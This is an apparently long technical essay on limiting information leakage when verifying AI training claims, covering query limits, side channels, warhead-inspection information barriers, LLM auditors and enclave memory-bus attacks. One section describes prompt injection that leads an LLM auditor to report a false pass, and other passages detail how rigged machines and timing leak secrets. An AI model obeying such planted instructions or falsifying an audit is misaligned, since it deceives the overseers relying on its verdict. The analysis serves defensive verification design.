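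Capping the number of questions also works, but only if the cap is small. If the verifier chooses three thresholds, the top of the remaining range is still 2.4 times the bottom. With five, it is only 1.24 times the bottom, which may already be precise enough for a rival to use in planning its own training.

Another option is to stop after the first failure. Vaudenay analysed a case like this in TLS, where a padding error ends the session. An attacker who gets only one failure has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the last byte of a block and a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing the last two, so the attack is no longer very practical.

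The same rule protects a compute figure less well, because the verifier can start with a threshold near 10^28 and lower it in steps until the first failure shows roughly where the figure lies. This is much slower than halving. With ten questions, the verifier can now distinguish only 11 bands, each spanning a factor of about 1.9. Narrowing the figure to a band 1% wide could take almost 700 questions, but a system that answers thousands would still give it away.

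### Refusals, crashes and disagreements

If a prover accepts every threshold it would comfortably pass and refuses the others, its refusals are as informative as failures. Both sides can largely avoid this by agreeing on the threshold before the run starts, when the final compute figure doesn't yet exist, although the thresholds the prover will accept may still reflect its plans. After the run, Cankaya's rules leave little room for refusal, because a prover that can't produce the records behind a challenged hash fails the check.

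The lack of a reply can reveal the result of a check, even if nobody intends it to. In IPsec, a protocol for protecting network traffic, the receiver discards a badly padded message and records the error in a log for auditors. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still learn whether the padding was valid from the receiver's inactivity or the auditor's activity. Likewise, a verifier that sees technicians arrive to investigate a fault learns that the check failed, even if the system doesn't report the result.

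An attacker can also cause faults deliberately. Some smart cards hold a secret key, and an attacker who disturbs the card during a calculation can sometimes work out parts of the key from the wrong results. Designers therefore suggested that the card check each result before sending it. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, described a potential attack that this check doesn't stop, because the attacker only needs to know whether the card returned a correct answer. If the disturbance hits a step that matters only when a particular key bit is 1, a correct answer shows that the bit is 0.

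Cankaya cites this work because the evaluation environment, which releases no verdict when its machines disagree, has the same weakness. The verifier could build its own machine to give a wrong verdict whenever the model has, for example, more than 128 layers, so it wouldn't need to disturb anything from outside. The other machines would then disagree, and the verifier would learn one bit about the architecture from the missing verdict. A fixed compute threshold wouldn't prevent this, because the machine can base its fault on anything it has seen.

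The two sides must account for such leaks when they agree on a fault rate. Cankaya puts the leak at one bit per event, which is correct if every check counts as an event but far too low if only faults count, because the verifier also learns which check failed. Three faults in 1,000 checks can carry the 27.3 bits of the earlier example. If the two sides expect 1% of honest checks to fail and therefore tolerate ten faults in 1,000, up to about 78 bits can leak, far more than the 28-bit sketch requires.

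One possible remedy is to let any two of the three machines outvote the other, so that no single machine could suppress a verdict. But the verifier would then have to trust the third party's machine not to side with the prover, which weakens the soundness of the check.

Alternatively, the system could release one verdict for a batch of 1,000 checks, so that the verifier would learn only whether something in the batch had gone wrong. This would require very reliable equipment. If one honest check in 10,000 failed at random, about 90% of batches would produce a verdict, but if one in 100 failed, almost none would.

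## When the inspector writes the test

Batching reduces the number of verdicts, but the predicate determines which secret each verdict reveals. When everyone expects a run to pass, comparing its total with 10^26 reveals almost nothing. But if the inspector's programmers number the layers from zero and store the layer number in an eight-bit signed integer, which can't go above 127, the program crashes on any model with more than 128 layers. The crash looks like an ordinary bug, but it reveals that the model has more than 128 layers, as the rigged machine's fault did in the previous section.

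The prover can't prevent this by withholding the number of layers, because the predicate needs it to count the operations. Cross-checking the outputs of several machines doesn't help either if they all run the same program.

The format of the answer can also leak information. When Cankaya's system finds no problem, it returns the challenged hashes. If the program could list 300 hashes in any order, the order alone could carry about 2,041 bits, enough for more than seventy copies of the 28-bit architecture sketch. Cankaya therefore wants outputs too minimal to hide information in.

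### What a verdict may depend on

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, is the strictest condition on a program that handles secrets. It requires that changing the secret never changes anything the observer can see. A program that always prints "received" meets this condition, but no useful predicate can, because its verdict has to change when a training run exceeds the limit.

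Sabelfeld and Myers proposed a weaker condition called delimited release. The parties list the facts that a program may reveal, such as whether the total is below 10^26. If two sets of records agree on every listed fact, the program must give the same output for both. The program with the layer bug fails this condition, because a run with 100 layers and a run with 150 can both be below the limit and still produce different outputs.

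The listed facts refer to the records as they stood at the start. Otherwise a program could replace the total with a huge number whenever the model has more than 128 layers, and then answer the approved question about the altered total. Sabelfeld and Myers give rules for automatically checking a program's text that reject any program that changes a value before releasing a fact about it. The rules also reject some harmless programs, such as a predicate that adds up the total step by step in one variable, and the author of such a predicate would have to rewrite it.

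Delimited release limits what a program may reveal, but not who chooses what it reveals. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers introduced in 2001, requires that an observer who can change some of the inputs learn no more than one who only watches the outputs. A program that lets the verifier set the compute limit fails this requirement, because the verifier can search for the total compute by trying different limits. The verifier may still pick which records to examine, as long as an honest prover passes whatever it picks.

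| Program | Noninterference | Delimited release | Robust declassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints "received" | met | met | met |
| Compares the total with a fixed limit | not met | met | met |
| Same, but crashes above 128 layers | not met | not met | met, if the verifier can't change the code or inputs |
| Compares the total with a limit the verifier enters | not met | met for each question | not met |

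A verification program would need to meet both of the weaker conditions, in versions that count crashes and delays as outputs, since the simplest versions compare only runs that finish. Even then, the program can do harm if the list of facts it may reveal is badly chosen. If the two sides agree to list "more than 128 layers", a program that reveals this fact still meets both conditions.

### Why reviewing the code is hard

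The prover could ask its own experts to read the program and look for hidden questions, but by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its output depends on, say, the number of layers. For example, a program might run an unrelated calculation and print the number of layers only if that calculation ends. Determining whether the program leaks this number requires determining whether the calculation ends, and Turing proved that no general method can do that.

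A real predicate would have a time limit, so in principle the reviewers could try every input. That would be feasible for the 28-bit sketch, but the records around it contain trillions of bits. The program might misbehave only when one particular 256-bit value appears in those records, and random testing would almost certainly never find that value.

Rice's theorem still allows reviewers to prove that a particular program is safe, and the prover can refuse any program that they can't prove safe. The verifier therefore has to write its predicates so that a proof is possible. A restricted language makes this easier. It might have no access to clocks or networks, a fixed maximum number of iterations for every loop, and labels that follow secret data through the program. An automatic checker can then examine each program, though it will reject some harmless ones.

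Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built something similar for AI services that process private prompts. Their library for the programming language Rust labels data with the user it came from. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, then checks that the program can't send the data out without first recording what it sends, to whom and why. The recording added only 0.44% to an AI agent's running time on a benchmark. However, they assume that the service provider won't hide secrets inside innocent-looking messages, because the messages would stay on record and could expose it. A foreign intelligence service might accept that risk if it expected nobody to decode the record.

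A simpler option is a fixed menu of pass/fail predicates that experts from both sides review once, at length. A finished run never changes, so a menu of 20 predicates can reveal at most 20 bits about it, however often the verifier runs them, provided the equipment never fails. But the verifier can't check for a kind of violation that nobody thought of when the two sides wrote the menu.

### Information barriers in warhead inspection

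Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. Gamma rays can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but their spectrum also depends on its materials, mass and geometry, so it could reveal the design. Sastre (1988), in *CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology)*, proposed a way for two countries to use such information while keeping it confidential. Devices of this kind, now called information barriers, analyse the secret measurements internally and show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

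The two sides agree in advance on what the inspection device will check. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that some devices check a list of attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, and that the parties have to negotiate every attribute and threshold before using them. A prototype that US researchers built for the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, measured six attributes. Other devices compare the object with a template recorded from a trusted warhead. These need no list of attributes, but they have to store the template, which is itself secret.

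Brookhaven National Laboratory built a working prototype of CIVET in the early 1990s. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that US officials tried it on warheads and warhead components in several exercises. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001), a joint American and Russian evaluation, describes how the design was meant to earn both sides' trust. The device had no operating system and ran only the agreed code. The two sides were supposed to compile the source code into machine instructions separately and compare the results byte by byte. The inspecting side also supplied a memory card with a check value for every word of the program, and the processor halted at the first mismatch.

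The Russian experts liked the simple hardware, the detailed documentation and the lack of an operating system. But they wanted a way to find places where someone could have inserted extra functions, and they had no description of the commercial compilers and software libraries used to build the code. The missing description weakens the byte-by-byte comparison, because two copies of the same compromised compiler would produce identical programs with the same hidden function.

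Vanier and colleagues also worried about a program that shows a false result when it detects a hidden signal, such as a radioactive label on the object. They recommended testing the device on reference samples above and below the threshold. These tests would catch a changed threshold, but probably not a program that responds to a hidden signal, since the samples wouldn't produce that signal.

Sandia National Laboratories had similar trouble with its Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), a template device from 1999–2001. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, which presents its successor, lists two weaknesses in the original. One component that processed the detector's signals sat outside the protected case, and a logic chip held data that the software checks didn't cover. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon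 and colleagues, 2024) describes Sandia's design for a third version, in which one half handles all the secrets and the other lets only non-sensitive messages through.

Kütt and Glaser conclude that after thirty years nobody has demonstrated a viable system for measuring classified objects. The host would have to accept the measurements, and the inspector would have to trust the result, perhaps by examining the device afterwards. No system has met both conditions at once, because researchers couldn't show that the electronics had no hidden switches or side channels. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system." Philippe and d'Errico (2020) write in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* that someone could even manipulate hardware below the level of individual transistors.

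Some researchers have responded by using much simpler electronics, or none at all. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer whose processor has only about 4,200 transistors. Engineers designed that processor in the 1970s, when nobody could have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection. The barrier sorts the gamma rays into twelve energy bands, compares them with the template and finds subtle differences in two to three minutes. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used neutron detectors without electronics to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016).

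An old home computer could add up the declared operations of a training run, but it couldn't re-run them. If the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP run took a million steps, repeating just one of them at a million operations per second would take over a million years. Cankaya therefore has fast, untrusted chips re-run the operations and a small trusted machine compare the results. The fast chips are never given the result the prover claimed, so they can't copy it. This helps with soundness, but the prover still has to let the verifier's complex hardware handle its secrets, and the warhead researchers never managed to make that acceptable.

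### When the predicate is a language model

Some rules are hard to write as a short program because checking them takes judgement, such as whether training data contain anything hazardous or whether code matches its documentation. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, gives these checks to a large language model (LLM) inside an enclave. The LLM reads the prover's files and answers the verifier's questions, but a filter lets out only True, False, Unsure or Error. With four possible answers, each answer carries at most log2 4 = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits.

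Less restricted answers would leak more. Cankaya mentions an AI inspector by Hausenloy and Li that returns a verdict, a confidence level and the evidence it relied on. A confidence level given as a whole percentage could add as many as 6.7 bits to each answer, not counting the evidence.

Rowstron argues that 80 bits are too few to reconstruct model weights or a 256-bit key. This is right for a single session, but four sessions could in principle release 320 bits, so the prover also needs a limit on the number of sessions. The 80 bits are also nearly three times what the architecture sketch requires.

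The bigger problem for the prover is that the verifier writes a new predicate, in plain English, with every question. If the verifier asks whether the model has more than 128 layers, a reliable auditor will reveal the answer. Rowstron warns of this, giving the example of a verifier asking for a secret key one bit at a time. His main safeguard is the limit on the number of questions, but he adds that the system could easily let the prover approve each question first.

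To test the system, Rowstron treated the public code behind 21 computer science papers as if it were private. A second LLM acted as the verifier and broke five broad questions into smaller ones for the auditor. The verifier concluded that the code implemented the paper in 18 cases, partly implemented it in two and did not implement it in one. Rowstron judged the verifier's conclusions in those last three cases to be correct. In a second round, the verifier received the wrong paper for each set of code, and in all 21 cases it concluded that the code did not implement the paper.

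Three of the broad questions concerned only the code, such as whether it seemed complete or whether its cryptography was correct. Switching the paper shouldn't have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the share at less than 20%, which fits only if the other two broad questions are included. If two auditors had to agree before a verdict came out, as in Cankaya's design, a 29% rate of disagreement would block more than a quarter of such verdicts. It would also give a malicious auditor a good excuse for a false answer.

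The limit of 40 questions may also be too low for audits like these. Seven of the 21 audits with the right paper used more than 40 in total, and the longest used 54, which would allow up to 108 bits to leak.

Rowstron tested the method without a real enclave. The auditor sent what it read to an outside commercial model, so the company running that model could potentially see the files, even though the verifier couldn't. A small model inside the enclave would avoid this, but Rowstron expects it to be a worse auditor.

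LLM auditors are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text the model reads. The verifier could put instructions in a question to make the auditor reveal more than it should, but the filter still lets only four answers through. The prover could put instructions in its files to make the auditor report a pass, and Rowstron sees no way to prevent this without making the audit worse. Instead, his system makes the prover commit to all its files before the audit, and the auditor records everything it reads in a signed log, so a prover that cheats leaves evidence.

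The verifier can't read this evidence because the detailed log is encrypted with the prover's key. Rowstron suggests that a suspicious verifier could turn to legal or contractual remedies. These may work between two companies, but no court could reliably force a rival government to hand over the key. He also suggests asking the auditor whether it sees signs of prompt injection, but an auditor that is already following the hidden instructions may give a false answer.

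### What safer questions cost the verifier

One remedy is to run only programs that both sides have signed. According to Cankaya, even very simple hardware can check the two signatures, however complex the program is. The signatures prevent anyone from swapping the program after the review, but the review may have missed something. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two public encryption standards. They think rivals could make such weaknesses much harder to plant by designing a system together and justifying every choice. In the earlier example, someone would have had to explain why the layer number needed a signed eight-bit integer.

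In exchange, the verifier gives the prover a veto. The verifier can't pursue a new suspicion until the prover has read and approved the program, and the prover may have good reason to delay. The prover also learns what the verifier is looking for.

The two sides could instead fix all the predicates before the prover commits its records. The verifier then can't use one answer to design the next question, so ten compute limits would sort a run into 11 bands instead of 1,024. But any bad question included at the start would remain. The verifier also couldn't examine old records with newer software, and a prover that knows every predicate in advance can plan its training around them.

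Drawing questions at random from an agreed list prevents the prover from predicting which ones it will face. If the list has 200 questions and each audit uses ten, the verifier can still learn up to ten bits per audit, but the question it most wants to ask has only a 5% chance of coming up. Both sides have to contribute to the draw, since otherwise one of them could rig it. They also have to limit the number of audits per run, because repeated draws would eventually cover the whole list.

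The same odds apply to finding a violation. If only one of the 200 questions would expose it, the audit misses it 95% of the time. If 20 of them would, the audit finds it 66% of the time. The verifier loses little by giving up control of the questions when it is checking a compute limit, because it only needs to ask one question. But if it were checking a rule about hazardous training data, it would lose the chance to follow up a suspicious answer, which is a large part of what inspectors do.

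## Running time, memory use and job size

A verification program that outputs only the agreed verdict may still take twice as long to run on a model twice the size. Anyone who can time the job, or see how much memory and how many chips it uses, can therefore learn something about the model even when the program works as intended.

Who can see a job's running time, memory use and size depends on where it runs. In Cankaya's design, the verifier outside the building sees only how long the verdict takes to arrive. If the job runs in an enclave in someone else's data centre, the operator can't read the contents of memory. But without attacking the chip itself, the operator can see how much memory the job uses, which chips it occupies and how much traffic passes between them.

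### What a replayed training step shows

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token: two to compute the model's output and four to compute the gradients used to correct the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one step on 16 million tokens takes about 3.9 × 10^19 operations. If 128 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, replaying this step takes about 13 minutes.

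An observer who knows the speed of the chips can use the 13 minutes to calculate the product of parameters and tokens, but not either number separately. A model with 810 billion parameters and a step of 8 million tokens would take just as long. Memory use can reveal the parameter count, because a common training set-up stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. That comes to 6.5 terabytes for the original model. The observer can divide memory use by 16 to estimate the parameter count, with some error from the space taken up by intermediate results.

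The table gives rough rules for how each observable depends on the model and the way it was trained.

| Observable | Parameter count | Sequence length | Precision | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | proportional | up to 8% extra at 8,192 tokens, up to 134% at 131,072 | about half as long at half the bits, if the chips support it | waiting and idle chips add to it |
| Memory | proportional, often 16 bytes each | longer sequences need more space for intermediate results | fewer bits take less space | every extra copy of the model adds to it |
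| Chips reserved | a larger model needs more | little effect until memory runs out | fewer bits may need fewer chips | model copies times chips per copy |
| Data moved between chips | gradients, often 2 bytes per parameter | little effect if the tokens per step stay the same | proportional to the number of bits | determines how many exchanges happen, and when |

The traffic between chips can be the most revealing of the four. Developers commonly divide a large model by spreading each layer over a group of chips, which then exchange partial results about four times per layer for each portion of data. A model with 126 layers therefore produces about 504 bursts of traffic per portion, and an observer who counts them learns the depth, which is 8 of the 28 bits in the architecture sketch. The observer can then use the depth to estimate the width, because the parameter count in a common design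 is roughly 12 × depth × width². If the depth is 126 and the observer knows the parameter count to within 5%, seven of the sketch's 256 possible widths remain, including the true one of 16,384.

Waiting can affect running time as much as arithmetic does. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, cite measurements from a supercomputer on which up to 96 participants trained a shared model. Communication time per round rose from about 33 seconds to 275 as participants joined, though each sent the same amount of data as before. They point out that nobody has yet used these times to work out who took part, but the measurements do show that the signal is large.

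Hiding one observable may achieve little if another stays visible. Suppose the prover replays a random number of tokens each time, so that the running time reveals little about the model. An observer who can see how much training text the job loaded can still work out the model's size by dividing the running time by the amount of text. Kotevska and colleagues note that separate privacy guarantees for separate channels don't guarantee anything about the combined view unless the channels are independent. Limits based on counting outcomes don't have this problem. Five possible running times and four possible memory sizes make at most 20 combinations, or 4.3 bits, however closely the two are related. But such a limit covers only the observables included in the count, and Kotevska and colleagues add that no list of channels can be shown to be complete.

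The prover can remove some of these observables by always using the same machines. Cankaya argues that an exact replay needs only enough information to add the numbers in the original order, not the original hardware. The evaluation environment could therefore be a fixed cluster, perhaps as small as three server racks, that every job occupies completely. An observer would then learn nothing about the original run from the number of chips, but a larger model would still take longer to replay.

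### Reading a model's size from its power use

Some researchers want to use these signals for verification. In Hausenloy and Li's AI inspector, software feeds a recording from the chips' built-in sensors to Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Cankaya, the recording in their demonstration covered power, utilisation, memory, clock speeds and temperature. From these, the inspector judged whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one, and how large the model was. Cankaya gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how precisely the inspector could judge size.

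*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* investigates the narrower question of whether patterns in power use over time can distinguish the training of large language models from other work. Its recordings come from a single chip that trained and ran Llama and Qwen models, and also trained an older language model and an image classifier. Because the chip didn't exchange gradients with others, its power use lacks one of the most regular features of a large training run.

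The inspector's first judgement leaks nothing about an honest prover, because the verifier already knows that the job replays training, but the second does leak information. A rival that obtained the sensor readings without permission could also use the same tool, and raw readings have no useful leakage limit. Five signals, recorded once a second at one byte each, produce over 30,000 bits during the 13-minute replay. Most of this is noise and repetition, but nobody could guarantee that the rest is less than 28 bits.

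### Rounding times up, and what it costs

A prover can limit what running times reveal by rounding them up. The system holds each result until the next permitted time, a technique called bucketing. If there are b permitted times, each job can leak at most log2 b bits through its duration.

The overhead depends on how much the jobs vary in length. The table's figures are for jobs assumed to last between 30 minutes and 16 hours, with as many lasting 30 minutes to one hour as 8 to 16 hours. Each permitted time is a fixed multiple of the one before, so with five classes the permitted times are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours.

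| Time classes | Limit per job (bits) | Limit for 1,000 jobs (bits) | Total time compared with no padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 times |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2,322 | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3,322 | 1.2 times |

Padding every job to the longest case closes this channel completely, and in this example it multiplies the total time by 3.6. How much chip time this wastes depends on what the observer can see. If it sees only when the verdict arrives, the chips can start the next job while the finished verdict waits, so padding only delays the verdict, by up to 15.5 hours. A verifier that may ask about years-old records can surely tolerate that. If the observer can also tell whether the chips are busy, they have to keep working or stay reserved, and the prover pays for all the extra hours.

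Padding memory in the same way wastes more. A replay of a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes, so reserving the full 6.5 terabytes would take nearly 60 times as much memory as the job uses. The two sides also have to agree on the longest case in advance. If a job runs past that limit, it produces no verdict, and this has to be counted as another possible outcome when measuring the leak.

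Random delays hide a job's running time less well than rounding does. Cankaya's gateway may release messages in batches or at random moments, but only batching puts a firm limit on how much information leaks. If the gateway delays each verdict by a random amount of up to an hour, the verifier learns little from one job. But over 1,000 jobs of the same length, the delays average out, and the verifier can estimate the true duration to within about half a minute.

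Real systems don't release results at exact times either. *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems* found that blurred boundaries between the classes make bucketing less effective, though it still significantly reduces the capacity of the timing channel. An observer who can measure the blur and relate it to the job can distinguish more than b outcomes, so log2 b is no longer a strict limit. Releasing the verdict from a separate device whose timing can't depend on what the job did would help.

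### When a thousand jobs leak 50 bits instead of 2,322

The table's limit for 1,000 jobs assumes the worst case, in which the observer learns something new from every job's time class. In cryptography, a technique called blinding keeps the total leak far lower. The server combines each message with a fresh random number before decrypting it, then removes the number's effect. An attacker therefore cannot choose what the server works on, and for a given key the decryption times are independent random draws from the same distribution.

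The order of the rolls reveals nothing about the die, so only the tally matters, meaning how many times fell into each class. With n observations and b classes, each count lies between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)^b tallies. The leakage is therefore at most

b · log2(n + 1) bits,

a bound that Köpf and Dürmuth published in 2009. For five classes and 1,000 observations, it comes to about 50 bits, compared with 2,322 without blinding. The true number of tallies is smaller still, because the five counts have to add up to 1,000. That leaves about 42 billion tallies, or 35.3 bits.

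Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, prove tighter bounds that apply directly to the chance of guessing the key in one try. They also show that blinding and bucketing together preserve semantic security, the standard requirement that an encrypted message reveals nothing useful about its contents to an attacker with realistic computing power. This result covers encryption keys but not a model's architecture, which no cryptography hides from someone measuring running time.

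A verification job benefits from the lower bound only if its running time is a random draw that depends on nothing but the secret. Earlier jobs can't influence it, nor can anything the observer knows or chooses. Replaying randomly drawn training steps would come close to meeting this condition, provided the verifier never learns which steps the system drew.

Cankaya's design doesn't meet this condition, because the verifier picks the hashes. It can plot each running time against the step's position in the training run and might see, for example, when the prover switched to longer sequences. The machines could instead draw the steps internally and keep the choice secret, but then the verifier would have to trust the draw, and the verdict could no longer list the hashes.

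The condition fails if a machine is malicious. No verdict comes out until all the machines agree, so the slowest one determines the time. If the verifier's machine deliberately finishes late, it can choose a time class for each job and send 2.3 bits per job, which brings the limit back to 2,322 bits.

### A schedule that only slows down

Predictive mitigation, which Askarov, Zhang and Myers introduced in 2010, gives a low limit on leakage without the independence condition. The system predicts when each result will be ready and releases it at exactly that time. As long as the predictions hold, the timing reveals only that they held. If a result isn't ready in time, the system switches to a slower schedule, which in the simplest version applies to all later jobs.

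With the same five classes, jobs take one hour each until one needs longer. From then on, every job takes at least two hours, and so on up to 16. The observer sees a sequence of 1,000 times that never decreases. There are about 42 billion such sequences, one for each tally, because a tally can be arranged in increasing order in only one way. The limit is therefore 35.3 bits again, but now it holds even if the verifier's machine sets the delays.

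The disadvantage is that a single long job slows down every job after it. A malicious machine could push the schedule to 16 hours on the first day, though it would gain almost no information. The two sides could reset the schedule every month to recover the lost speed. With about 83 jobs a month, the limit would then be 21 bits a month, or about 253 bits a year.

### Six side channels in a working platform

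Google operates a platform called Confidential Federated Compute, which gathers encrypted data from people's devices and calculates statistics inside enclaves, so that even its own staff can't see an individual's data. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, all of them at Google, examined what a malicious insider could still observe. They list six side channels:

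- the length of the messages between enclaves
- the timing of those messages
- the amount of memory an enclave uses
- where in memory the program reads and writes data
- where it fetches its instructions
- when the stored data change

Anyone who monitors the network can observe the first two. Reading the memory total requires remote access to the host machine, where ordinary performance tools show it. Observing the last three currently requires full control of the host.

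The researchers demonstrated two leaks. In an early version of the software, an encrypted message was 190 bytes long if a user's record fell into an existing category, such as Reddit on Android, and 217 bytes if it added a new one, such as Reddit on iOS. An insider who watched the network and could add records from fake users could therefore tell which of the two a particular person had contributed. Memory use also revealed when a record added a category, because the table of categories expands whenever it reaches certain fixed sizes. In their test, adding one entry beyond about 712,700 caused a visible jump in memory use.

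Bell-Clark and colleagues have implemented a fix for leaks through message length and proposed one for leaks through memory use. Both use differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that changing one person's data barely changes the odds of anything an observer might see. The message-length fix adds a random amount of padding to each message, scaled to the most that one person's data could change the message's length. If that maximum were 27 bytes, their formula at a moderate privacy setting would add about 257 bytes on average. The padding doesn't grow with the message, so the relative overhead halves each time the number of categories doubles.

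The memory fix makes the table expand at a random point before it is full. At the same setting, the formula makes the table expand about 42 entries earlier, which is negligible in a table of 700,000. The other four channels remain open. For the pattern of reads and writes, the researchers suggest existing methods that disguise which memory locations a program uses, though these make the program slower and use more memory.

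These fixes add little overhead because they only have to hide one person among many, but a prover's architecture affects every part of the job. Padding of 257 bytes can't disguise the difference between 6.5 terabytes and 13, and noise large enough to do so would add about as much overhead as always reserving the maximum. Kotevska and colleagues describe the same difficulty for research institutions, whose contributions may contain millions of related records. A guarantee designed for one record becomes too weak to be useful when it has to cover them all. In training verification, noise designed for one record could hide whether a particular document was in the training data, but hiding the model's size would still require fixed time classes and fixed memory.

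## Enclave hardware and physical emissions

Fixed running times and memory sizes protect a job only from observers who measure it from outside the machine. Anyone who can open the server can attach equipment to its memory, and a radio receiver in the next room may pick up enough of the hardware's emissions to identify a model's layers. Researchers demonstrated both methods in 2025 and 2026, in one case with a device that cost about $50.

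### Owners and inspectors

The owner of a machine has it for years, controls its operating system and can open its case at any time. If the owner is the prover, it already knows the secrets inside, so it would tamper with the hardware to get a false claim accepted or to smuggle out the results of undeclared training. A foreign inspector wants the secrets, but it visits rarely and under escort, and it doesn't control the software. Its best opportunity to get them is through the equipment it may leave behind, such as network taps, sensors and its own machine in the evaluation environment.

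The hardware owner most dangerous to the prover is one who doesn't already have the prover's secrets. A cloud company or a third country that hosted the evaluation environment would have both the access and a motive to steal them. Enclaves are supposed to make such a host safe to use.

### What an enclave leaves visible

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's operating system never has. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's current Blackwell chips, data stay protected in the main processor's memory, in GPU memory, on the link between the two, and on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

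Encryption hides the enclave's data but not how the program uses it. The host's operating system manages memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and can find out which page the program needs next. Other programs on the same processor may be able to tell which parts of its shared cache, a small, fast memory, the enclave has used. Someone with physical access can also watch the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an enclave's memory addresses crossed these wires unencrypted.

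Memory access patterns could reveal a lot about the training data. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. If a layer uses 8 of 128 experts for each token, there are about 1.4 trillion possible choices. An observer who sees which experts' weights the program reads could therefore learn up to 40 bits per token and layer. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites two studies that reconstructed users' text from such choices. But it isn't clear how much of this is visible from outside an enclave. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody has systematically studied how enclaves leak language models' memory access patterns.

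The encrypted data can leak information too. Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypt to the same result. An observer can't read the values directly, but can see when one stays the same or returns to an earlier state. If the weights were in the main processor's memory, this could reveal that a training step left some layers unchanged, which might be a technique worth copying.

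### Three attacks on the memory bus

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM work on DDR4, an older type of memory, and TEE.fail works on the current type, DDR5. The table's sources are SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), and a statement from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM. SGX is an older Intel design that protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine.

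| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | physical access to the server | under $1,000 | the key that signs an SGX machine's attestations | Intel: outside the scope of its protection |
| Battering RAM | limited physical access to the motherboard | about $50 | the ability to read and change memory that SGX protects; the attack also breaks SEV-SNP | Intel: outside scope, but an integrity mode on newer chips helps |
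| TEE.fail | physical access and control of the operating system | under $1,000 | attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine; signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 | Intel and AMD: outside scope |

The attacks are also quick. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took 45 minutes, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Earlier research put the cost of equipment for watching the memory bus at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

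Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with physical access, and that it had said so in 2021. It doesn't plan to list either attack in the public register of vulnerabilities, and it advises customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Intel also told the TEE.fail researchers that a software update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors, so an update wouldn't stop that attack.

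This is a reasonable position for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's guards. It is much less helpful between rival governments, because the party with physical access may be the one the enclave is supposed to keep out.

Guards wouldn't stop attacks that need only software. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023), the first software attack to break SEV-SNP's protection against changes to memory, and HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights from changes in encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google found a weakness that let attackers load malicious microcode, the processor's lowest-level software, on AMD machines. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, cites two further attacks on SEV-SNP, RMPocalypse and Heracles.

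### Leaked secrets and forged attestations

An attacker who reads an enclave's memory can learn far more than the verdict, so a limit of log2 m bits no longer applies, but the verdict can still be correct. A forged attestation is worse for the verifier, who can no longer tell whether the agreed program ran.

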